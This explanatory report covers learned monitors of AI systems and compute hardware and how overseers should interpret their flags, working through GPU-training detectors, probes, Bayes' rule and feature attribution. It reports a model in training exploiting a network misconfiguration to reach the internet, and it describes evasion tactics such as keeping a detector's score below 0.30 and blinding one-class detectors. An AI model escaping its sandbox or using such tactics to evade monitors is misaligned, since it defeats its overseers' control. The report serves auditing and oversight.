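# Explaining flags from learned monitors of AI systems to auditors and overseers

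## What a learned monitor's flag is, and who has to justify acting on it

A learned monitor is a statistical model that watches an AI system, or the hardware running one, and raises an alert when the activity looks like a violation of some rule. Engineers fit the model to recorded examples instead of writing the rule into it by hand, and it then gives each new stretch of activity a score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to watch other AI systems in training, evaluation and deployment. After an alert, somebody has to decide whether to stop a training run, question a company or accuse a state, and has to give reasons for the decision, but the monitor supplies only a score.

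UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, says that monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and trigger automatic safeguards or human review in time to prevent harm. It also says that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". NIST (2026), the American standards agency, had reached much the same view in March, and added that the field lacks a common terminology.

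The monitored system is the AI system or hardware that the monitor observes. The monitor's numerical output is its score, *s*. Someone chooses a threshold, *τ*, and the monitor raises a flag whenever *s* > *τ*. A reviewer examines individual flags and decides whether to escalate them. An overseer is anyone outside the monitor's own team who must act on flags or judge such action, such as an auditor, a regulator, a treaty verifier or a board.

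### Four kinds of monitor

What a flag means depends on what the engineers gave the monitor to compare with.

A classifier of hardware signals learns from labelled examples of both the work it should flag and the work it should not. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from GPUs, the processors that run most AI work, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. They labelled some 1,400 runs as training (adjusting a model's weights), inference (using a finished model to answer requests) or other work, and fitted a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees whose combined votes give a score for training. A flag from this monitor means that the readings resemble those of known training runs, not that anyone has observed a model being trained. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification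 with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, built a similar classifier that takes its signal from a coil around the power cable, outside the chip, and so does not depend on telemetry that an operator could fake.

Different people will choose different thresholds. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set a low threshold and accept false alarms, and a cloud company to set a high one to avoid bothering legitimate customers. The same evidence from one GPU can then raise a flag for the regulator but not for the cloud company.

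A one-class detector is trained only on permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a single GPU drew while it did the work its operator had declared, and fitted an isolation forest to those recordings alone. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and scores each point by how few splits it takes to separate it from the rest, so unusual points score higher. Each score covers five seconds of current, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores for separate recordings of declared work. A flag therefore means only "unlike the declared work". Hidden training, open training and computing unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score does not indicate that training is more likely. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while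 a classifier fitted on the same GPU raised no flag. Both results were correct, because the two monitors' flags mean different things.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. To build one for deception, engineers collect activations from passages they have labelled deceptive or honest, and fit one weight to each activation. The score is the weighted sum *w · h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A flag means that the activations resemble those of the deceptive examples in whatever respect best separated the two sets. The resemblance may reflect deception, role-play, or a subject that came up more often in the deceptive passages. Probes are appealing because they read a model's internals. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*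 argues that a monitor that sees only outputs cannot use what a model holds internally and does not express.

A language model can also serve as a monitor, reviewing an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning text that current models produce), or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that letting a weak monitor read the chain of thought makes a stronger agent easier to monitor. The flag is a verdict, roughly "I judge this harmful", and it can come with a rationale in fluent prose. Of the four kinds of monitor, only this one produces a flag that already looks like an explanation. However, the rationale may not describe what produced the verdict, and its fluency is no evidence either way.

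Developers use these monitors in layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system that OpenAI made public in October 2026. Probes that need little compute screen activity and err on the side of false alarms. A reviewer model reads the reasoning and tool use behind whatever the probes flag, and an investigating agent then reconstructs events, running its own code where that helps. OpenAI also passes a random 5% of the activity that the probes cleared to the next stage to find what they missed. Activity from its frontier reinforcement-learning runs skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer model. An overseer who asks why such a system raised an alert will get a different answer for each layer.

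Monitors that read activations and transcripts also depend on features of today's models that may not last. AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* sorts the evidence into four surfaces: internal activations, chain of thought, external actions, and communication between agents. The report counts more than twenty ways these surfaces could degrade. For instance, if developers move to models that reason in hidden internal states, language-model monitors lose the text they read.

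In a personal summary of the report, Taylor thinks that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught at present. But by December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were reporting from pre-release tests of new models that many of the properties this depends on were weakening, some faster than expected. An overseer who cites a monitor's past record to defend a decision should check that the record still applies to the model in question.

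### The flagged GPU

In an invented case, an international agreement requires companies to declare any training of large models. A data-centre operator has declared that a certain GPU only serves a finished language model to customers. The verifier has a coil on the GPU's power cable and a classifier of hardware signals. At 2:10 one morning, the classifier's score rises to 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80, and stays there for eleven minutes.

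The verifier sees a trace of electrical current, a score, a threshold and a clock. She does not see code, weights or prompts, and operators would be unlikely to accept a monitor that revealed them. A score of 0.91 does not mean there is a 91% chance that this operator cheated, because that chance also depends on how common cheating is among operators.

The operator replies that the GPU served its model all night, and that a customer had sent a batch of very long documents. This could explain the flag, because long documents require a lot of prefill, the phase in which the model processes the prompt. Computing speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode, the phase in which the model generates the answer, so the two load a GPU differently. Kimpson ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on recordings of declared work. The version hardened against evasion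 flagged every window of prefill as training. The unhardened version flagged only 2.4% of prefill, but missed one of the hidden training runs. The verifier therefore has to check the operator's explanation rather than dismiss it or take it on trust.

She can respond in four ways. She can look again by rescoring the recording and watching the GPU for another week, which takes almost no effort. She can request the night's job records and customer logs, which creates work for the operator and reduces confidentiality. She can inspect the machine. Or she can recommend a sanction, such as a fine, a suspension or a public accusation. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to police the use of nuclear material. An anomaly starts an investigation but does not establish a violation, and the operator may have a legitimate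 reason for it, such as an honest error or a necessary change to the workload.

### Four questions about one flag

The verifier can ask four things about those eleven minutes:

- Is the flag correct?
- Why did the monitor score the case so high?
- What did the monitored system do, and why?
- What response is warranted?

They sound like stages of one inquiry, and it is easy to answer one and believe that one has answered another.

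Suppose an analyst shows that a steady, high power draw pushed the classifier's score past 0.80. That may explain the score well, but it would explain it equally well if the GPU had been reading long documents, so it doesn't help the verifier judge whether the flag is correct. Conversely, the job records might prove that the GPU was training, while the score was high only because a fan had failed and the chip ran hot. The flag would then be correct by luck, and it would be a mistake to trust the monitor more because of it.

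Whether a flag is correct depends on what the agreement counts as a violation. Kimpson included runs that performed training computations but discarded every update to the weights, and the one-class detector flagged every window of them. If the operator's engineers had been running a benchmark of this sort, the GPU would have performed training computations without anyone training a model. Motive is even harder to infer from a flag, because a secret project, a customer's order that the sales team forgot to declare and an engineer's late-night test could all leave much the same trace. The verifier will need records and interviews to tell them apart.

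AISI defines monitorability in two ways, which differ because a system can be easy to catch but hard to understand. The primer defines it as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published the same day, defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch the system.

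Technical knowledge alone cannot settle how to respond to a flag. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections gave each side a chance to spy on the other. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

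A response can also be warranted before anyone has answered the other questions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later. The responder did not need an explanation of the score before starting the review, and waiting for one would have been foolish.

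### Who owes reasons to whom

That responder is the overseer's counterpart inside the developer, a reviewer who works fast and owes reasons mainly to colleagues, especially the team whose run may have to stop. These reasons will often be thin. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) points to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Who has the authority to act is also unclear to outsiders. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis that looked for named owners of such decisions and found none in public for some of them, including the decision to pause or restrict a model.

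A company's internal auditors must be able to tell the board whether the company's process for handling flags works, but they need not show that a given flag was correct. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists what they might give assurance about, including monitoring, incident response, escalation and the controls for overriding a decision.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who are given inside access by a developer. They have to satisfy both the developer, which knows the system better than they do, and a public that cannot see the evidence. Statutory auditors act under a law, and their findings may end up before a regulator or a court. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses that audits do not produce accountability by themselves, but information that others must understand and use. The audited party will attack any weakness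 in the method, and a finding that rests only on a monitor's flag is easy to attack. UK AISI has no such statutory role over developers, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not wish to mandate requirements.

Treaty verifiers have the hardest audience to convince, since it includes the accused state and its experts. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that verifiers should give up on tamper-proof hardware and aim for assurance that tampering would leave traces, as the IAEA does. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power draw. Kimpson has since reported one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though only for a single GPU running one small model.

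The operator needs to know which GPU the monitor flagged, when, and what the flag means, so that it can tell which records would clear it. A full account of how the monitor computes its score would also show operators how to evade it. When Rahman and Tajdari gave a simulated evader the inner workings of their classifier, one tactic was to train only while the score stayed below 0.30 and switch to other work whenever it rose above that. Tactics of this kind evaded the classifier up to 94% of the time, until the defenders refitted it. The verifier therefore has a fair reason to keep the mechanism secret, as long as her case rests on job records that the operator can dispute. If her case rests on the score alone, keeping the mechanism secret leaves the operator with nothing to dispute.

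## How a score becomes a flag, and how often the flag is right

The verifier can estimate the probability that a flag is right if she knows how often the monitor errs on known cases and roughly how common violations are. Published evaluations usually report the error rates in detail but omit how common violations are.

The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Raising the threshold tends to lower both, so a monitor has a different pair of rates at each threshold. Either rate alone means little, since a monitor that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

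### Choosing a threshold

Engineers can set the threshold using either known attacks or innocent data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, set it to catch 80% of the known attacks in the training data. Kimpson set it so that 5% of innocent recordings scored above it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) derives an acceptable false-positive rate from the number of cases reviewers have time to read, then uses scores on innocent traffic to find the threshold that gives that rate. This method needs no examples of violations, which an overseer may not have. The consequences of a wrong decision also matter. A verifier who responds to flags with a phone call can tolerate more false alarms than one who responds with a fine.

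The rate at which a detector raises flags can fall below or above the rate engineers aimed for. Kimpson aimed for 5%, but on the test day the detector flagged only 0.6% of the time the GPU spent generating text and 0.1% of the time it sat idle. The threshold was based on an idle recording that happened to score higher than idle time on the test day. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, built a probe to predict when an AI agent is about to give a secret to another agent that keeps asking for it. Raghav wanted to interrupt about 5% of innocent episodes, but a threshold set on the probe's training episodes interrupted 29% of innocent episodes in the test.

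Coarse scores cause a different problem. Suppose a language-model monitor rates transcripts from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to 3% of the innocent ones. No threshold can bring the false-positive rate below 3% unless the monitor never flags anything. Kimpson had a similar problem at the bottom of the scale with a conventional classifier fitted for comparison. It gave 98.8% of declared work a score of exactly zero, so a threshold at the 95th percentile was also zero, and a vote for training from just one of its 500 decision trees was enough to raise a flag.

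### From error rates to a probability

On runs held out of the fitting, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.90% of model training and 3.06% of everything else. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio: a flag is about 32 times as likely when the GPU is training a model as when it is not.

The likelihood ratio says how far a flag should move an opinion that the verifier already holds. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and is simplest in odds:

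posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a violation before the flag, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Suppose the verifier's classifier has Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, and one monitored case in 1,000 is a violation. The prior odds are then 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 32 gives posterior odds of roughly 32 to 999, so the probability that a flagged case is a violation is about 3%.

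Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are violations, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 99,900 cases, or 3,057. Of the 3,156 flags, 99 are right.

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39% of their classifier's flags were right, a measure known as precision. They made no mistake in the arithmetic. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, so a flag was likely to be right before anyone looked at the telemetry. They computed the rates on 30-second windows, and for the published figures to agree, about 54% of those windows must have been training. With the error rates held fixed, precision depends only on the base rate:

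| Share of cases that are violations | Share of flags that are right | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (the test corpus) | 97% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 78% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 31 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 309 |

Nobody knows which row applies to an AI treaty, because there is no record of how often operators cheat on one. Two governments can therefore agree completely about the monitor's accuracy and still draw different conclusions from the same flag. A government with other reasons to suspect the operator might put the probability of cheating at 10% before the flag and 78% after it. A government without such reasons might put it at only 3% after the flag.

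Better detection would hardly help either of them, because even if the classifier caught every training run, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 32.3 to 32.7. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise the ratio to 323, and at a base rate of one in 1,000 about a quarter of flags would then be right. For half of flags to be right at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

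What counts as a case also matters. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows. If the 3.06% rate held for a GPU serving customers round the clock, an innocent operator would get about 88 flagged windows per GPU per day.

Test sets for other monitors also differ from real use in how common attacks and failures are. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a detector on a test set in which 87% of runs were failures. For one version of the detector, precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and to 0.06 if 1% did.

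The same arithmetic applies to human judgement. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people read records of AI research work and gave a probability that each assignment contained sabotage. If a probability of 50% or above counts as a flag, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so a flag did little to raise the odds of sabotage. If 1% of assignments contained sabotage, 1.6% of the flags would be right.

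Some monitors in real use are right about much more than 3% of their flags. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside companies. Analysts who reviewed its alerts judged 34% to be true, 17% to be real but harmless activity (mostly by the companies' own security testers), and 49% to be false. The most frequent true alerts concerned exposed credentials, which are fairly common, and two earlier tiers of the system had already filtered the sessions that reached the analysts. The base rate among those sessions was therefore probably much higher than one in 1,000.

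OpenAI's figures for the monitor on its internal coding agents, reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, suggest a very low false-positive rate. In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs, and about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them deliberate tests. Even if every alert had been false, the rate would be below one in 10,000. The detection rate is harder to estimate. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, but employees can report only what they notice.

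### What a score of 0.91 is worth

A monitor's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 91% of cases scoring 0.91 are violations. Calibration holds only for a population with a particular base rate. Rahman and Tajdari describe their classifier's output as a calibrated probability that a run is training, but they weighted the examples during fitting so that training and other work counted equally, regardless of how many runs of each they had.

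Suppose the verifier's score is calibrated for a population in which half the cases are training. A score of 0.91 then means odds of about 10 to 1, and because the starting odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also about 10. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the probability of training is then 1%. This is lower than the 3% for flags in general because they cover every score above the threshold, including scores near 1, which are stronger evidence than 0.91.

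### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Papers often summarise a monitor's performance with a single number that does not depend on the threshold, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of violations from innocent cases gives 1.

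The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area beneath it. Most of that area comes from thresholds that no overseer would use. A monitor that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 2% and everything at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.98.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case with real data in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure through corrupted files, conflicting orders and similar obstacles. A language-model judge compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done, and labelled the false claims. The researchers then fed the transcripts to a second, open-weight model and trained a probe on its activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 in separating 37 runs that contained false claims from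 295 that did not. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught all 37. At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 1% it caught seven (18.9%).

Those percentages make the monitor look more accurate than it is, because Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false positives per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent across turns, a 2% false positive rate per turn would flag about 28% of innocent runs. The likelihood ratio for a whole run would then be about 2, whereas dividing 56.8% by 2% gives 28. Errors within a run are probably related, so the true ratio should lie between the two. There are also so few positives that detecting one more or one fewer would change the detection rate by nearly three percentage points.

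Other monitors show the same gap. A monitor tested in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of cases at a threshold that was supposed to hold false positives to 5%. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879 but would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. Studies outside AI also report AUROC alone. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the main studies validating the tools that American courts use to assess defendants before trial rarely give precision at the thresholds in use.

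Strict thresholds are also hard to test. An evaluation with fewer than 100 innocent cases cannot measure a 1% false-positive rate, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves those entries blank for that reason. Finding no false positives in a small sample is only weak evidence that the rate is low. The auditors of AI research gave none of the 49 honest assignments a 90% probability of sabotage, but even with a true false-positive rate as high as 6%, 49 honest cases would produce no false positives one time in twenty.

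### A detector that knows only permitted work

Kimpson's one-class detector needs no examples of violations. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings, which covered three kinds of declared work (prefill, decode and idle) as well as training and other undeclared work. The recordings used to fit the detector, set its threshold and test it came from separate days.

During the test, the detector scored a window of the latest five seconds of current once a second. An alarm began when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold, and it ended after five in a row scored below it. The test day included 188 usable episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, of training hidden among declared text generation. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

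The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. The other half-hour was decode, with no false alarms. Because that period is so short, Kimpson's 95% upper bound for decode is 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about one every ten minutes. The test day included no prefill, which is the operator's explanation in the running case, so the figure of one false alarm in 8.8 hours does not cover the case the verifier has to judge.

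The detector also depends on a complete record of the declared work. Kimpson considers a case in which nobody cheats, but inspectors record decode and forget the rest. The effect depends on where the record is incomplete.

If the recordings used to fit the detector and those used to set the threshold both lack idle periods, the monitor is in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU is idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the inspectors will find out the first time the GPU is idle.

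If idle recordings are left out of the fitting but still used to set the threshold, the detector gives them high scores. Those scores raise the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then misses all 188 episodes of hidden training and raises no alarm on declared decode or idle. Inspectors would see the same result if the monitor worked and the operator were honest.

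By Bayes' rule, a window without a flag lowers the odds of training by a factor of about 88 at Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, but does not change them when the monitor is blinded.

Inspectors expose the fault with a positive control, in which they give the monitor work they know is training and check that it raises a flag. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of such windows and the blinded one flagged 0.17%, so a single control run is enough to tell them apart.

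A control that is too easy can still make a faulty monitor look sound. In another test, Kimpson added 18 windows of openly run training to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work, but it still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, so a control that used open training would not have revealed the problem. The verifier in the running case would do better to have the operator train a small model on the flagged GPU, alongside normal customer traffic, at a time she chooses.

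### Twenty-two flags from one cable

The score in the running case stayed above the threshold for eleven minutes, or 22 half-minute windows. Treating these as 22 independent pieces of evidence would overstate the probability of training. The first flag raises that probability from one in 1,000 to 3%. If each later flag also multiplied the odds by 32, the second would raise it to 51% and the third to 97%.

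Multiplying like this is valid only if the monitor's errors in different windows are independent. The second flag's likelihood ratio is the probability of another flag after the first if the work is training, divided by the same probability if the work is innocent. If a batch of long documents caused the first false alarm, it will almost certainly cause another. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and so is the ratio. The eleven minutes rule out innocent causes that last a few seconds, but they are little evidence against a cause that lasts all night. Kimpson's three-of-five rule has the same limitation, since neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds of data.

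Raghav measured how strongly false alarms cluster. Episodes in which the agent kept its secret had a median of 23 scored calls to the model. If each call had a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors were independent, 69% of those episodes would have at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because some episodes collected several flags and others none. An operator whose ordinary business resembles training will therefore draw flags repeatedly, and the tenth flag will add almost no information to the first.

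A second monitor does not help much if it reads the same material. Raghav paired the probe with detectors that read the text of the conversation and required both to agree before stopping an agent. With the same limit on interrupting innocent episodes, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaks, while the probe alone caught 10. Raghav recommends passing flags to a reviewer with different information. For the verifier, that information is the job records, because whatever misled the classifier is unlikely to have altered them.

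### Staged violations and real ones

All of these error rates come from violations that researchers staged, and a monitor can learn to detect the staging rather than the violation. Abbasi and colleagues trained a text detector on a synthetic benchmark of hijacked agents, where it reached an AUROC of 0.999. On a second benchmark it scored 0.520, barely better than chance. The detector had learned from the many traces left by the templates that generated the first benchmark's text. For example, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training examples and 5% of the attacked ones. A language-model monitor trained on neither benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the second, but fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be right if 2% of sessions were attacks.

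Probes have similar problems. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested five deception probes on data unlike their training data. Their AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.72, and at a 1% false-positive rate they caught between 2% and 8% of the deceptive cases.

False-positive rates may not carry over either, because they depend on which benign sessions the researchers included. The Abbasi detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of a harder benign set. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 12% of its flags would be correct if the rest were ordinary sessions, and 4% if the rest were like the harder set.

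It is hard to say whether the real rates for the flagged GPU would be higher or lower. Large-scale training may be easier to recognise than Rahman and Tajdari's runs, which used at most eight GPUs at once, and they expect the heavy communication between machines to make it recognisable. But they also list kinds of ordinary data-centre work that they did not test, including serving a model to many users at once, which is this operator's business. The 3.06% rate was therefore measured on innocent work that did not include the kind this operator does.

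In Kimpson's recordings, the hardened version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier flagged every window of openly run training, but it also flagged every window of prefill. If the verifier uses that version and the job records confirm that the GPU spent those eleven minutes reading long documents, those results imply that a flag was certain whether or not the operator was cheating. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and her estimate returns to the one in 1,000 she started with.

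## How feature-importance explanations are calculated, and why they disagree

A reviewer who asks why a monitor gave a case a high score will usually receive a list of features with a number beside each. The methods that produce these lists calculate different quantities, so two methods can rank the same features in opposite orders for the same flag. An overseer therefore needs to know what quantity the numbers represent before relying on them.

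A feature attribution divides one score among the input features, while feature importance summarises a monitor's behaviour over a whole dataset. Power draw might matter most across thousands of recordings, even though an unusual pattern of memory use produced the high score on the flagged GPU. An importance ranking can help an auditor review the monitor as a whole, but it doesn't show the operator why the monitor flagged those eleven minutes.

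The methods are easy to compare on a very small monitor. Suppose it receives two readings, power draw and temperature, and each is either 0 (low) or 1 (high). The two readings always match, and each value occurs half the time. The monitor's score equals the power reading and does not depend on temperature. Suppose the GPU is training exactly when power is 1, so the monitor never makes a mistake. In the flagged case, both readings are 1.

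### Rankings over a whole dataset

Permutation importance measures how much worse a monitor performs when someone shuffles the values of one feature. An analyst shuffles the power readings among the cases in a labelled dataset, leaves everything else in place, runs the monitor again and records the increase in errors. In the small example, a shuffled power reading matches the case's label only half the time. The error rate rises from 0 to 50%, so power has an importance of 0.5. Shuffling temperature adds no errors, so its importance is 0.

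Real monitors often have many features that carry nearly the same information. Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 features from their nine signals, and 13 of these are basic statistics of power draw, such as its mean, median and maximum. If an analyst shuffles only the mean, the classifier can still use the median. Each of the 13 can then look unimportant even if the classifier would fail without any information about power. Shuffling all 13 as a block avoids this.

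Gain importance applies only to models built from decision trees. A tree sorts cases by repeated splits, such as "power above 0.5", and the fitting software chooses splits that reduce the error on the training data. A split's gain is the size of that reduction. A feature's importance is the total gain from its splits, although some software reports the average gain per split, which can change the ranking. In the small example, the best prediction before any split is 0.5 for every case, with a mean squared error of 0.25. One split on power brings the error to zero, so power has a gain of 0.25 and temperature has none.

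A split on temperature would have reduced the error by just as much. Software fitting a tree to these data would have to pick one of the two splits, by column order or at random, and the feature it picked would get all the credit. Gain is calculated from the training data, so a split that fits only noise also gets credit. Neither gain nor permutation importance shows whether a high reading raises or lowers the score.

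### Explaining one score

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the monitor with a linear formula near the flagged case. The software makes many altered copies of the case and runs the monitor on each. It then fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and reports the coefficients as the explanation. In the small example, if the software varies the two readings independently, a plain linear fit gives the score exactly as 1 × power + 0 × temperature.

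The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. It also depends on how many features the user allows in the linear model, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out. A random forest's score changes in steps, so if the copies differ only slightly, they may all get the same score, and every coefficient will be zero. If they differ widely, the coefficients describe an average slope that may not hold close to the flagged case. On Rahman and Tajdari's full dataset, logistic regression, which uses a linear formula, was 89.8% accurate, compared with 98.2% for the forest.

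Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the flagged score and the average score of a comparison group. SHAP is a widely used method, and software package, for calculating them. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes the calculation as starting with no feature values and adding them one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in the expected score when its value is added. Contributions depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

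φᵢ = Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / [*n* × C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)]

Here *n* is the number of features, and *S* is a set of features that come before feature *i*. The sum runs over every possible *S* without *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the features in *S* have their flagged values, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size. With 166 features the sum has about 5 × 10⁴⁹ terms, so software either samples them or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as trees.

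The formula does not specify how to calculate *v*(*S*). A monitor cannot run with an input missing, so "removing" a feature means averaging the monitor's output over values the feature might have had. The interventional (or marginal) version keeps the features in *S* at their flagged values and draws the others from the comparison group, ignoring any correlation between the two sets of features. The conditional version draws the others only from cases that match the flagged case on *S*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

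### One flag worked by hand

In the small example, the average score is 0.5 and the flagged score is 1, so there is 0.5 to divide.

In the interventional version, setting power to 1 raises the expected score by 0.5, whether it is set before or after temperature. Setting temperature to 1 does not change the expected score, whether power is already set to 1 or still drawn from the comparison group. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for power and 0 for temperature.

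In the conditional version, every case with a temperature of 1 also has a power of 1. Whichever reading is added first therefore raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each reading a Shapley value of 0.25, so temperature gets half the credit even though the monitor never uses it.

| Method | What the number measures | Power | Temperature |
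|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Rise in error rate after shuffling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gain importance | Fall in squared error from splits | 0.25 | 0 |
| LIME, readings varied independently | Slope of the local linear fit | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley value | Share of the gap when someone sets the inputs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | Share of the gap when someone learns the readings | 0.25 | 0.25 |

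*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example of the same form to argue for the interventional version. It reasons that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the quantities behind those inputs affect one another in the world. SHAP's developers had proposed the conditional version in 2017, but it was hard to compute, so they approximated it with the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the better definition and warn against "improving" it.

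One argument for the conditional version is that the interventional calculation relies on scores for impossible inputs. In this example, it needed a score for a chip that is hot while drawing little power, which never happens. A real monitor isn't trained on such inputs, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, but they still affect the explanation. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model whose outputs look harmless on impossible inputs.

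The interventional version measures how much the expected score changes when someone feeds the monitor a given reading. The conditional version measures how much someone's estimate of the score should change when they learn that reading. This measure would be useful to a verifier who could see a chip's temperature but not its power draw. However, it would mislead an operator contesting a flag, who might prove that a broken fan had caused the high temperature, only to find that correcting the reading did not change the score.

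### Compared with what

A Shapley value also depends on the comparison group. In the small example, if a share *p* of the group draws high power, the interventional value for power is 1 − *p*. For the same monitor and flagged case, the value is 1 if the group is idle GPUs and 0.1 if nine in ten GPUs in the group draw high power.

Suppose the verifier's classifier gives declared decode an average score of 0.05 and declared prefill 0.85. The flagged score of 0.91 is 0.86 above the decode average, and dividing that difference among the features may produce an impressive list, but the score is only 0.06 above the prefill average. The operator says the GPU was reading long documents, so prefill is the relevant comparison, and it would show the verifier that the score hardly distinguishes between the two explanations. An attribution calculated against the whole training dataset could hide this.

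Sarpong and Commey list other common reference points, including the average of the data and a row of zeros. A row of zeros makes little sense for hardware signals, because no working GPU has zero power draw, memory use and clock speed.

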